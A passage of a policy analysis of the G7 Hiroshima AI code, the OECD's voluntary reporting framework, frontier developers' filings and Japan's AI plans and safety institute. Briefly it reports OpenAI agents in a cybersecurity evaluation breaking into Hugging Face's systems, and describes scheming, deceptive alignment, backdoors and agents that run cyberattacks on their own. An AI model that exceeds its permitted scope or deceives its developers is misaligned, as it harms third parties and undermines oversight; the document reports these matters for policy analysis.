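The Seoul commitments are the main evidence that a stronger text was possible in 2023. Less than seven months after the Hiroshima code, leading developers agreed in a voluntary text to a point at which they would stop. The G7 could have asked for the same thing by adding one sentence to Action 5, which already calls for risk management policies. That sentence would have asked each developer to state in its policy the result at which it would not release a model.

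The idea of setting risk thresholds for frontier AI was already available in October 2023. Anthropic, an American developer, had published a policy with capability thresholds that September. On 27 October, three days before the Hiroshima code came out, the British government published a menu of safety practices for frontier developers. The first was to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the right safeguards were not in place. The menu was for reference, and companies were not required to follow it. Britain, a G7 member, endorsed the Hiroshima code the same week, although the code did not include thresholds.

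One reply is that the Seoul text required less agreement than a G7 text. Britain and South Korea needed only the agreement of companies that wanted to sign, and a company that disliked thresholds could stay away. Japan needed the agreement of six other governments and the EU. Resistance might also have come from Europe rather than Washington. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued that the AI Act should govern foundation models through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Governments that wanted to protect their own young AI companies from the EU's rules might have been wary of thresholds in a G7 text too.

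This reply is strong against a threshold set by governments but weaker against one set by each company, because a French or German company could then have chosen its own threshold. The three governments' preference for codes of conduct also arguably gave them a reason to want a good code. At Seoul, the leaders of all the G7 members took note of the companies' commitments in their own declaration, although taking note of commitments is easier than negotiating their wording.

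The Seoul commitments may have built on the Hiroshima code in the sense that a series of meetings got companies used to making promises. But the practices the two texts share, such as external red-teaming, protection of model weights and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, were already in the White House commitments. The main thing Seoul added was the threshold, which can't have come from the Hiroshima code because that code doesn't contain one.

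The reply about time is stronger. By October 2023, only a few developers had worked out what a threshold would look like. OpenAI published its first framework of this kind that December, and Google DeepMind followed days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies that agreed at Seoul might have refused seven months earlier, when they knew less about what they would be promising.

The Hiroshima code, however, did not need any company's consent. Governments issued it and then asked companies to follow it, so they could have described a practice that most developers had not yet adopted. They did so elsewhere, for instance by asking developers to work on international standards that did not yet exist. They also had until the end of the year to finish the code, and the public statements do not explain why they finished it in October.

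The comparison therefore shows that the option existed, that at least one member government was recommending it, and that major companies soon accepted it, but not that all the members would have agreed to it by 30 October 2023. The members could probably have obtained a clause asking companies to set their own thresholds, but probably not a threshold set by governments, a compulsory outside examiner or a penalty, because nobody obtained those from American developers without a law.

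### What this means for Japan's responsibility

A stronger text was possible, but that does not show that Japan prevented it. There is reasonably good evidence that Japan preferred soft rules, but a company-defined threshold would have fit that preference because it is itself a soft rule. The charge that Japan diluted the text would be serious if another member proposed such a threshold and Japan discouraged it. If no member proposed one, Japan shares responsibility for the omission with the others, including the United Kingdom, which had already published the idea.

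The lack of a shutdown provision is more awkward for Japan. Its communications ministry, which chaired the talks, had included one in its 2017 draft, to no known objection. OECD members, including Japan, accepted a similar provision six months after the Hiroshima code.

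## Whether the code changed what companies do

The code could have changed how companies test and release their models even if it was weaker than what the G7 might have agreed. Most of the public evidence comes from the OECD's reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire.

### How the reporting works

According to CAIDP, the OECD piloted the questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024. When the permanent version opened on 7 February 2025, 13 companies had committed to take part, seven of them Japanese. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* gives 15 April as the deadline for the first reports.

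Each organisation writes its own answers, attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and files again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website. Only organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, are eligible, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

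For reporting under the code, the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which covers nearly all AI. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the organizations that have filed reports include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed two.

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

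1. Risk identification and evaluation
2. Risk management and information security
3. Transparency reporting
4. Governance and incident management
5. Content authentication, such as watermarks
6. Research on safety and societal risks
7. Human and global interests, such as digital literacy and development goals

Severe risk falls mainly under the first two sections of the OECD's questionnaire, but the OECD did not carry over the code's list of risks. None of the 39 questions mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication.

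| Question about severe risk | Does the questionnaire ask? | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | No | How the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" |
| Offensive cyber capability | No | How it protects its own systems and model weights |
| Loss of control or self-replication | No | How it identifies "emerging risks and misuse" |
| Stopping point | No | How it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, and how test results affect what it does |
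| Outside checking | It asks about outside experts but does not require them | Whether and how the organisation uses "external independent expertise" |
| Consequence | Possible removal from a public list | None; the OECD sets this out in its rules |

A developer of a very capable model could therefore answer every question without mentioning biological weapons.

The OECD's staff check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Under the same rules, the OECD may delist an organisation that files late, supplies inaccurate information or acts in a way "not in line with its submission". This penalty is mild, but it goes further than the code. However, the rules do not assign anyone to look for false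 answers or broken promises, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist, a rival or a whistleblower to report them.

### Who has reported

| Date | Organisations | Of which Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, first version | 19 | 7 |
| End of December 2025, first version | 25 | 9 |
| 2 October 2026, version 2.0 | 31 | 7 |
| 30 November 2026, version 2.0 | 35 | 8 |

*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, confirms the first total, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the organisations. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the whole first round. The later totals and the count of Japanese organisations come from the OECD's online list of reports.

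The Japanese total was seven both times, but some of the companies changed. Hitachi and ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, joined late in 2025, bringing the total to nine. ABEJA, SoftBank and Preferred Networks then did not file under version 2.0, although all three had pledged to. Ubie, a medical AI company, was the only new Japanese company in October 2026.

Sixteen of the 31 organisations had reported before and 15 were new. Nine of the newcomers were French, probably because France held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of version 2.0. 春夏冬 attributed the increase since 2025 to developers outside Japan, but many of the newcomers are better described as users of AI or makers of applications, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only newcomer widely known for building large language models.

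Severe risk depends more on which companies report than on how many.

| Developer | First version | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Amazon | Reported in October 2025 | Pledged, but no report listed |
| Cohere | No | Reported |
| Mistral | No | Pledged, but no report listed |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |
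| Leading Chinese laboratories, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | No | No |

Google's entry for 2026 is uncertain because the OECD's list for that year includes an American report with no company name. The 2025 list is also missing the company name next to the date of Google's report.

The Chinese laboratories are not eligible to report. China accepted the G20 principles in 2019, but it is not in any of the three groups of countries whose organisations are eligible. Meta and xAI are eligible because they are American, but neither has reported, and because the scheme is voluntary they don't have to explain why. Meta's absence is a real gap because it has released the weights of several powerful models for anyone to download.

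Pledges have also been a poor guide to which organisations will report. In May 2026 the OECD published a list of more than 50 organisations that had promised to report under version 2.0 (OECD, 2026). About 20 of them had done so by the end of November.

### What the OECD learned from the first round

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 OECD paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed the first 20 reports. It compared the answers by theme, following the questionnaire's seven sections, and described the results as preliminary.

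The OECD (2025) reported that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. Many organisations were also developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating risks, such as adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how a model behaves. In its summary of the findings, the OECD went further and described a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

One round of reports can't show that companies changed what they do. The analysis had no earlier reports or companies that had declined to take part for comparison, and no evidence beyond what the participating companies wrote. The finding about large firms is more believable, although large firms also have more staff to write good answers.

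Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the organisations stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Since they cited binding law even when reporting on a voluntary code, the law probably influenced their practices more than the code did.

Bogen and colleagues later read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave information on particular models, and one focused mainly on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. This variation would make it hard for a reader to tell whether one developer tests for biological risk more thoroughly than another. The researchers concluded that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management and recommended stronger verification.

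Some participating organisations also objected to a proposal to score or rank their reports. Bogen and colleagues describe these objections, which came up when the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations, most of them Japanese. The objection is understandable, since a ranking would penalise a candid company if nobody checked the other companies' reports. But without verification or ranking, a company gains little by writing a good report instead of a vague one.

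The best evidence that the code changed what companies do concerns their internal processes. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says participants told the OECD that preparing a report helped them coordinate and build expertise. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the exercise could push organisations with less mature processes to improve them, and give experienced ones an occasion to reflect. For example, an engineer filling in the questionnaire at a Japanese telecoms company might find that nobody handles misuse reports, and the company might then appoint someone. That would be a change in conduct, but it would do little about catastrophic risk unless the company was also building highly capable models.

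### What three frontier developers wrote

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed reports under the Hiroshima code in April 2025, and each had already published its own safety framework. If the code had added something on severe risk, the reports should contain a test, safeguard or threshold that was not in those frameworks.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tests for chemical and biological risks | Not named | Not named in the answers on identifying and testing risks |
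| Offensive cyber capability | Tests for it | Not named | Tests for it |
| Self-replication | Tests for "model autonomy" | Not named | Tests for "self-proliferation" |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels | A reference to its own policy | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Company's own framework, first published | December 2023 | September 2023 | May 2024 |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most informative of the three on thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The Hiroshima code has no such stopping point. OpenAI attributes these thresholds to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it also cites for its tests of chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks.

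OpenAI also answered the question about outside experts at some length. It had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with the research groups METR and Apollo Research, whose tests of its o1 model covered autonomy and scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions). But OpenAI had already published those results in o1's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

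OpenAI's answer on security is more likely to contain something extra. The company said it had a dedicated insider-threat team and that its security measures were independently audited at least once a year. The questionnaire gathered these details in one place, which is useful to anyone worried about the theft of model weights. OpenAI also said it gives access to unreleased weights only to people "whose roles require it". That rule is stricter than the code and more likely came from OpenAI's promise to the White House in July 2023.

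Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much less. Nearly every answer directs the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. A few answers give information directly, for example that staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for severe risks, when they join. Someone who reads only the filing would not learn that Anthropic tests its models for biological risk.

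The rules allowed Anthropic to refer readers of its April 2025 report to its website, which may well be more useful than a long questionnaire. But *Voluntary Commitments*, a page of the site's Transparency Hub, now describes a framework published in December 2025, eight months after the filing. A reader who follows the report's directions may therefore find a later policy than the one the report was meant to describe. This makes it hard to use the reports to judge whether a company's promises became weaker or stronger.

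Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below each level. If AI is progressing unusually fast, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. The levels cover misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Deceptive alignment is much closer to loss of control than anything in the Hiroshima code.

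Google's answers on identifying and testing risks omit biological and chemical weapons, even though the framework it had already published covered them.

In their answers on risk identification and testing, none of the three companies attributes a test or a threshold to the code. Only OpenAI's and Google's frameworks came out after the code, so only they could have drawn on it. Four days before the G7 published the code, OpenAI had already announced the team that wrote its framework.

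A filing can still make a company's own policy slightly more binding. OpenAI repeated its rule on "Critical" models in its filing to the OECD, so breaking the rule would arguably be a ground for delisting. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at that level for cyber capability, is the obvious one to check against the rule. But the OECD would have to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient, and its staff do not assess the substance of filings.

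### Conduct outside the reports

On 9 April 2025, nine days before the OECD published Google's first filing, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune considered this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. The Hiroshima code also calls for a public report on every significant new release. Google published documentation later that month, but such a delay could keep outsiders from learning about a dangerous capability before millions of people can use it.

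Meta and xAI, which never reported, offer a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, assessed AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It said that Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute thought all these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

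The legal deadlines explain the behaviour of all five companies, while the Hiroshima code explains that of three at most. If reporting on the code had been the main cause, only the companies that reported should have changed what they do. However, five companies are too few for a proper test, and those that reported may have set an example for the rest.

The companies' own explanations also suggest that the law influenced them more than the Hiroshima code did. On 28 May 2026, the day the OECD launched version 2.0, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements". It names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice as texts it is designed to meet. Anthropic wrote its December 2025 framework, which covers CBRN threats, cyber offence and loss of control, to comply with the same Californian law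 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's website lists the Hiroshima code nearby as a "related commitment".

The evidence therefore fits the view that the code made little difference to how frontier developers handle severe risk, though it does not rule out a small effect. A safety team may have used the code in an internal argument, or the annual filing may have discouraged a company from dropping a test it had once described. Published reports would not show either. The criticism that companies changed only on paper is a little too harsh for 2025, because most of the documents already existed.

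### Whether version 2.0 trades depth for breadth

Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* describes the first year's total of 25 reports as modest for a project backed by the G7. The OECD responded by making reporting easier. After a pilot with organisations from seven countries, it launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026.

The first version relied mostly on free text, and the new one adds multiple-choice answers, according to a guide from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put someone else's system to use) now see the questions most relevant to their role. It also includes questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own in a digital environment.

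Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the changes would encourage small firms with fewer resources to take part. The OECD (2026) said in the press release that it wanted to reach "beyond large model developers". Masaki expected more sectors and firms to adopt AI if a broad range of organisations shared their practices.

These are sensible reasons if the aim is trust between businesses, because a hospital or a bank is more likely to buy from a small supplier that can show how it handles privacy and errors. But the reasons have little to do with pathogens or cyberattacks, and a few hundred more reports from makers of scheduling software would not make a catastrophe less likely.

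The OECD's first version never asked about severe risks by name, so it would be unfair to say that the OECD gave up depth it previously had. The depth came from companies such as Google that chose to write about their thresholds. Multiple-choice answers could reduce it, because a ticked box for "uses risk thresholds" does not show where the thresholds are or what happens when a model crosses one. But a ticked box would give readers more information than Anthropic's references to its website did, and would make the comparison that Bogen and colleagues found so difficult much easier.

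The larger danger is that people will average the results across all the organisations that reported. In October 2026 there were 31, and only a handful of them trained models anywhere near the frontier, so an average would mostly describe companies that could not cause a catastrophe. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. Since the OECD now knows each organisation's role, it could analyse the model developers separately.

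Version 2.0's separate questions for developers also remove the best excuse for leaving out severe risk. In 2025 it would have made no sense to ask a preparatory school whether its AI could help build a nerve agent, but the OECD can now put that question to model developers alone. Its announcement mentions agentic AI, which may bring in some questions about control, but it doesn't mention weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication. Hector de Rivoire of Microsoft did raise cyber capability at the launch, warning that frontier models were advancing faster than anyone had collectively expected and pointing to their growing ability to find software vulnerabilities.

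## Whether promoting AI displaced attention to severe risk

The OECD's effort to bring smaller firms and users of AI into the reporting framework was part of a broader change. From 2025, much of the Japanese government's AI policy aimed to get people and companies to use the technology. This growth in promotion is easy to show, but it doesn't prove that work on severe risk shrank or that promotion caused it to shrink, since a government can increase both. Critics can read the change as a retreat from severe risk and blame Japan's taste for soft, inclusive texts, but their argument depends on those two further claims.

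### The AI Promotion Act and the first Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to slides from FPCJ (2025), a Tokyo centre that briefs foreign journalists, the Act treats AI as a foundation of economic and social development and as important to national security. It also commits the government to maintaining Japan's research capability, raising its competitiveness and writing a basic plan for AI.

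The government can also collect information, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and give businesses guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. These powers are better suited to harms that have already happened, such as a deepfake of a real person, than to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has not yet caused harm. The government could still ask about such a model, because the slides say its planned studies include collecting information on large technology companies' safety measures.

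The Act contains none of the notification and reporting duties that the ruling party's project team outlined in February 2024. This is some of the better evidence that Japan's domestic ambitions on severe risk shrank, although the outline was only a party proposal.

The case for promoting AI rested on Japan's low use of it and low investment in it. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤 2026), a set of slides by a Cabinet Office official, shows that 27% of individuals in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Japan's private investment in AI was less than a hundredth of the American total. A country with few frontier developers could reasonably see falling behind as a more immediate danger than severe risk from AI.

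Japan's cabinet adopted its first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". A short passage on risk covers hallucinations, bias, disinformation, crime and cyberattacks, which it says "understandably cause public anxiety". According to the plan, dispelling that anxiety would help people get into the habit of "trying out AI". The plan presents safety mainly as a condition for adoption and does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control.

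### The rewrite of July 2026

The cabinet replaced the plan in under seven months. On 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the first version, Takaichi ordered a fuller one for the following summer, with a roadmap for public and private investment. Her order appears in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), Cabinet Office slides on strengthening Japan AISI, the government-backed AI Safety Institute. The government had therefore planned a rewrite anyway, but Anthropic's model Claude Mythos made cyberattacks a more urgent part of it. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws with little human guidance.

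On 12 May 2026 Takaichi told her ministers to prepare cybersecurity measures as soon as possible. Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said Japan had to stop people from using Mythos to break into its systems, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. The government released a draft of the new plan on 19 June. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the government had models such as Mythos in mind when it warned of cyberattacks in the draft, and that it promised to work with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. The cabinet adopted the final text on 14 July, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026).

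The final text, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), presents the rapid spread of AI agents as the main change since December. It is much more specific about cyberattacks than the first plan, and describes agents that find a system's weaknesses and plan, carry out and revise an attack on their own. The government promises to use frontier AI to look for flaws in its own critical systems, to warn infrastructure operators and software vendors, and to have Japan AISI study the cyber abilities of AI models. One long item on this work involves 12 ministries and agencies. The plan also commits the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act in response to frontier AI.

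Weapons get much less attention. In a single item, the government says it will respond to cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism, including terrorism that uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The only method it gives is improving the ability to handle AI-related cyber incidents, which would do little against a biological attack.

The second plan does not mention loss of control. Its nearest equivalents are a warning about "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions" and a call to build control functions into the design of models. The plan lists "AI creating AI" as a technical advance, whereas the Hiroshima code listed models that train other models as a risk to examine.

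Promotion of AI grew in the same revision. Each plan has four sections, which cover adopting AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it. Each section ends with a list of initiatives, and the table shows how many there are.

| Plan | All initiatives | On adopting or developing AI | On severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 63 | 32 (51%) | 2 (3%) |
| July 2026 | 80 | 44 (55%) | 5 (6%) |

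The first plan has two initiatives on severe risk: the police response to AI-enabled crime, including cyberattacks, and the strengthening of Japan AISI. The second plan's are the review of rules in response to frontier AI, an item on terrorism and cyberattacks, two items on cyber defence, and the strengthening of Japan AISI again. The count is rough, because one item may cost a thousand times as much as another and a few items appear twice. Still, work on both AI promotion and severe risk expanded, and work on severe risk grew faster, from a very small base.

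### What Japan AISI can and cannot do

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the main evidence against the claim that safety work shrank in Japan. According to Japan's Cabinet Office (2024), the government set it up on 14 February 2024 to study ways of evaluating AI safety, after the United States and the United Kingdom had set up similar institutes. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research bodies. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body.

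Accounts of the origin of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) differ slightly. The institute's own *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) presents it as a result of discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process, while the Cabinet Office's slides give more credit to Britain's Bletchley summit of November 2023. The timing favours the Cabinet Office's account, because Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the institute's creation the month after the summit. If the Hiroshima process did contribute, the institute is one of its more concrete results on safety.

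Japan AISI advises the government, connects Japanese researchers and companies, and works with similar institutes abroad. It has published guides to safety evaluation, red-teaming, incident response and data quality, and a guidebook for chief AI officers. Its working groups cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. It has led work on joint testing in the international network of such institutes.

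These guides can help a hospital or a bank check an AI product, but they don't show whether a particular frontier model can design a toxin. In slides from April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan AISI could not yet build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, relied on work by partner institutes and contractors, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. It also wasn't checking models for backdoors (hidden ways of making a system misbehave). The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money.

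| | Japan AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | More than 200, with a target of 300 |
| Funding | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion |
| Role in the Cabinet Office's comparison | Guides and support for business guidelines | Tests and test platforms for frontier models |

The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. The American institute had about 30 staff in 2024, according to the same slides, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so small size alone doesn't explain the weakness.

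Takaichi's order of 19 December 2025 also called for a 200-person organisation on a par with Britain's. The roadmap in the Cabinet Office slides sets lower targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and gives no date for reaching 200. The British institute may have 300 staff by fiscal 2028.

Japan AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget gave it ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the previous year's supplementary amount. This was about 2% of the more than ¥400 billion that Takaichi said the government's economic package included for AI. Supplementary budgets are also one-off, which makes them a poor way to pay specialists whom private companies want to hire. The ruling party had asked for stable annual grants and salaries above the civil-service scale.

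The planned work covers some severe risks. According to the roadmap, Japan AISI will build a test environment and evaluate models for misuse, including the manufacture of chemical and biological weapons. It intends to start with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, as Anthropic did in October 2025. The main items in that agreement are sharing information on evaluations, developing tests and exchanging views, and they do not include access to unreleased models.

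### The Friends Group and the Tokyo meeting

The Friends Group is better evidence of Japan's own choices abroad than any G7 text, because Japan launched the group and hosts its meetings. At its launch in May 2024, Kishida promised to lead in formulating global rules on the appropriate use of generative AI, as Nordot (2024) reported. *Supporters*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, defines the group more loosely, as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". A government can meet that definition without agreeing to do anything about CBRN weapons, which are on the list in Action 1 of the code.

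The group first met in person in Tokyo in February 2025, where it launched its Partners' Community. In February 2026, Takaichi announced a second meeting in a video message to the India summit. Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* described the second meeting as a ministerial meeting on the "utilization" of AI. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it on 15 and 16 March. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives its stated themes as AI governance and social deployment. A state minister read out a message from Takaichi, who called AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy" (*The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

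The meeting's main product was the *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026*, a list of voluntary projects. In it the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divides the work between promoting governance and advancing social deployment. An annex describes what 20 governments, companies and other organisations will do, and those entries fall roughly as follows:

| Subject of the entry | Number | Share |
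|---|---|---|
| Adoption, skills or AI capacity | 5 | 25% |
| A mixture of adoption and governance | 5 | 25% |
| Governance, transparency or security in general | 9 | 45% |
| Severe risk from frontier AI | 1 | 5% |

The adoption entries include the United Nations Development Programme's plan to mobilise $10 billion for jobs and growth, and an online education programme by Japan's aid agency. The general governance entries include an Adobe seminar on labelling the origin of images, and a session by Singapore's media regulator on the risks of AI agents. Anthropic, whose entry is mixed, mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy but had published it long before.

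The one entry on severe risk comes from SaferAI, a European non-profit partner, which planned a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling "large-scale risks to society from frontier AI". Such modelling is useful because a threshold means little unless someone can estimate how likely a given capability is to cause harm. No government in the annex, including Japan's, offered anything comparable.

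This balance has a reasonable defence, since few of the 66 member countries and regions host a frontier developer, and those with unreliable electricity may need help with computing power more than a seminar on model weights. The projects also came from volunteers, so the list partly reflects what companies and agencies were already doing. Yet countries without frontier developers would still suffer from a pandemic or an attack on their banks. Even without their own laboratories, they could have discussed how to share warnings about dangerous models or whom to call during an incident.

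The answers to the six questions are mostly negative for the group's texts, and somewhat better for Japan's domestic plans.

| Text | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber capability | Loss of control or self-replication | Stopping point | Outside checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group's official definition | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| First AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | No | Cyberattacks in general | No | No | Evaluation by Japan AISI, with no duty on developers | No |
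| Action Plan, March 2026 | No, only "large-scale risks" | No, only security training and information | No | No | No | No |
| Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | CBRNE terrorism | Yes | No | No | Evaluation by Japan AISI, with no duty on developers | No |

On severe risk, the Action Plan is weaker than the Hiroshima code, which put weapons and offensive cyber capability at the top of its list of risks. The contrast overstates the change, because the plan is a work programme for governments and partners, while the code is guidance for developers. The Friends Group also seems to have had no programme on severe risk that could be displaced. But going by the record, the group failed to carry the code's most serious concerns into its own work, despite having nearly two years to do so.

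### The turn to adoption elsewhere

Japan moved in the same direction as most of its partners. Governments held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Japan took part in all three but hosted none, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Diplomacy*. CAIDP records that the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and an AI Adoption Roadmap in June 2025, under Canada's presidency. In November the European Commission announced a 16-month delay to its rules for high-risk AI.

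The trend continued even after Mythos. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, meeting in North Carolina, urged countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder companies' innovation, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). Japan's representative was Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister. Takaichi had told him nine months earlier to help build the 200-person safety institute, and the two assignments were evidently compatible.

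A change of vocabulary doesn't always mean less work on severe risk. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The Cabinet Office slides describe this as a move away from subjects such as transparency and robustness towards the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime. Counting how often governments used the word "safety" would show a decline, although attention to some catastrophic risks had increased. The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025 and turned towards competitiveness and national security, including tests of foreign AI systems.

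Japan's own influence on this shift toward promoting AI is hard to identify. The Paris summit preceded the AI Promotion Act by three months, and Canada chose the G7's themes for 2025. Shamir and Khullar blamed worldwide competition for the gaps in the Kananaskis statement. As one of seven members at Kananaskis, Japan could at most have resisted the trend.

### How promotion shaped safety work

Japanese ministers used the promotion of AI as the reason to raise budgets and staff for safety. If promotion had displaced safety, both should have fallen or stagnated as promotion grew. In January 2026, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry argued in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* that Japan was poorly prepared for incidents involving advanced AI, that this could discourage companies from using it, and that strengthening Japan AISI would therefore increase private investment.

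That justification affects what the institute works on. The ministry's list of planned benchmarks includes bias, disinformation, data leaks, security, agents, robotics and specific industries such as healthcare, but not biological or chemical weapons. The ministry's targets are one guide, one risk assessment tool, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme, most of which would benefit a company that sells care robots.

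Staffing plans show a similar emphasis. The Cabinet Office wanted ministries to send 13 officials to Japan AISI. Five would work on safety guidelines for particular sectors, data quality and certification, while three would work on AI security and national security. The other five would handle administration, foreign institutes and a survey of how people use AI. The government's aim of promoting AI seems to have shifted safety work towards ordinary products, which is a milder form of displacement than the critics' claim implies. Severe risk got more resources than before, but probably a smaller share of the new money than a government worried mainly about catastrophe would have given it.

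The case that the Hiroshima code itself displaced attention to severe risk is weaker. The best evidence is that, according to CAIDP, the G7's adoption roadmap uses the Hiroshima process as the basis for its section on building trust. The G7 could then point to existing work on trust while it concentrated on adoption. But no official in these texts treats the code as a reason to stop discussing severe risk. In the July plan, the Japanese government mentions its leadership of the Hiroshima process shortly before promising to lead international talks on the governance of frontier AI.

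Japan's attention to severe risk increased most clearly in May 2026, in its cybersecurity policy, while the government was still promoting AI. The increase followed the release of an American model and focused on the danger that model had demonstrated. Biological weapons and loss of control, which had not caused comparable alarm in Tokyo, received much less of the new attention.

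## Whether voluntary rules led to firmer ones

Loss of control became more pressing for governments after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. In September more than 20 political leaders cited incidents of this kind as a reason for international action. The rest of 2026 is therefore a fair test of whether the voluntary Hiroshima code would lead to firmer rules, since governments now had a concrete reason to want them.

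### From the May declaration to the September Call

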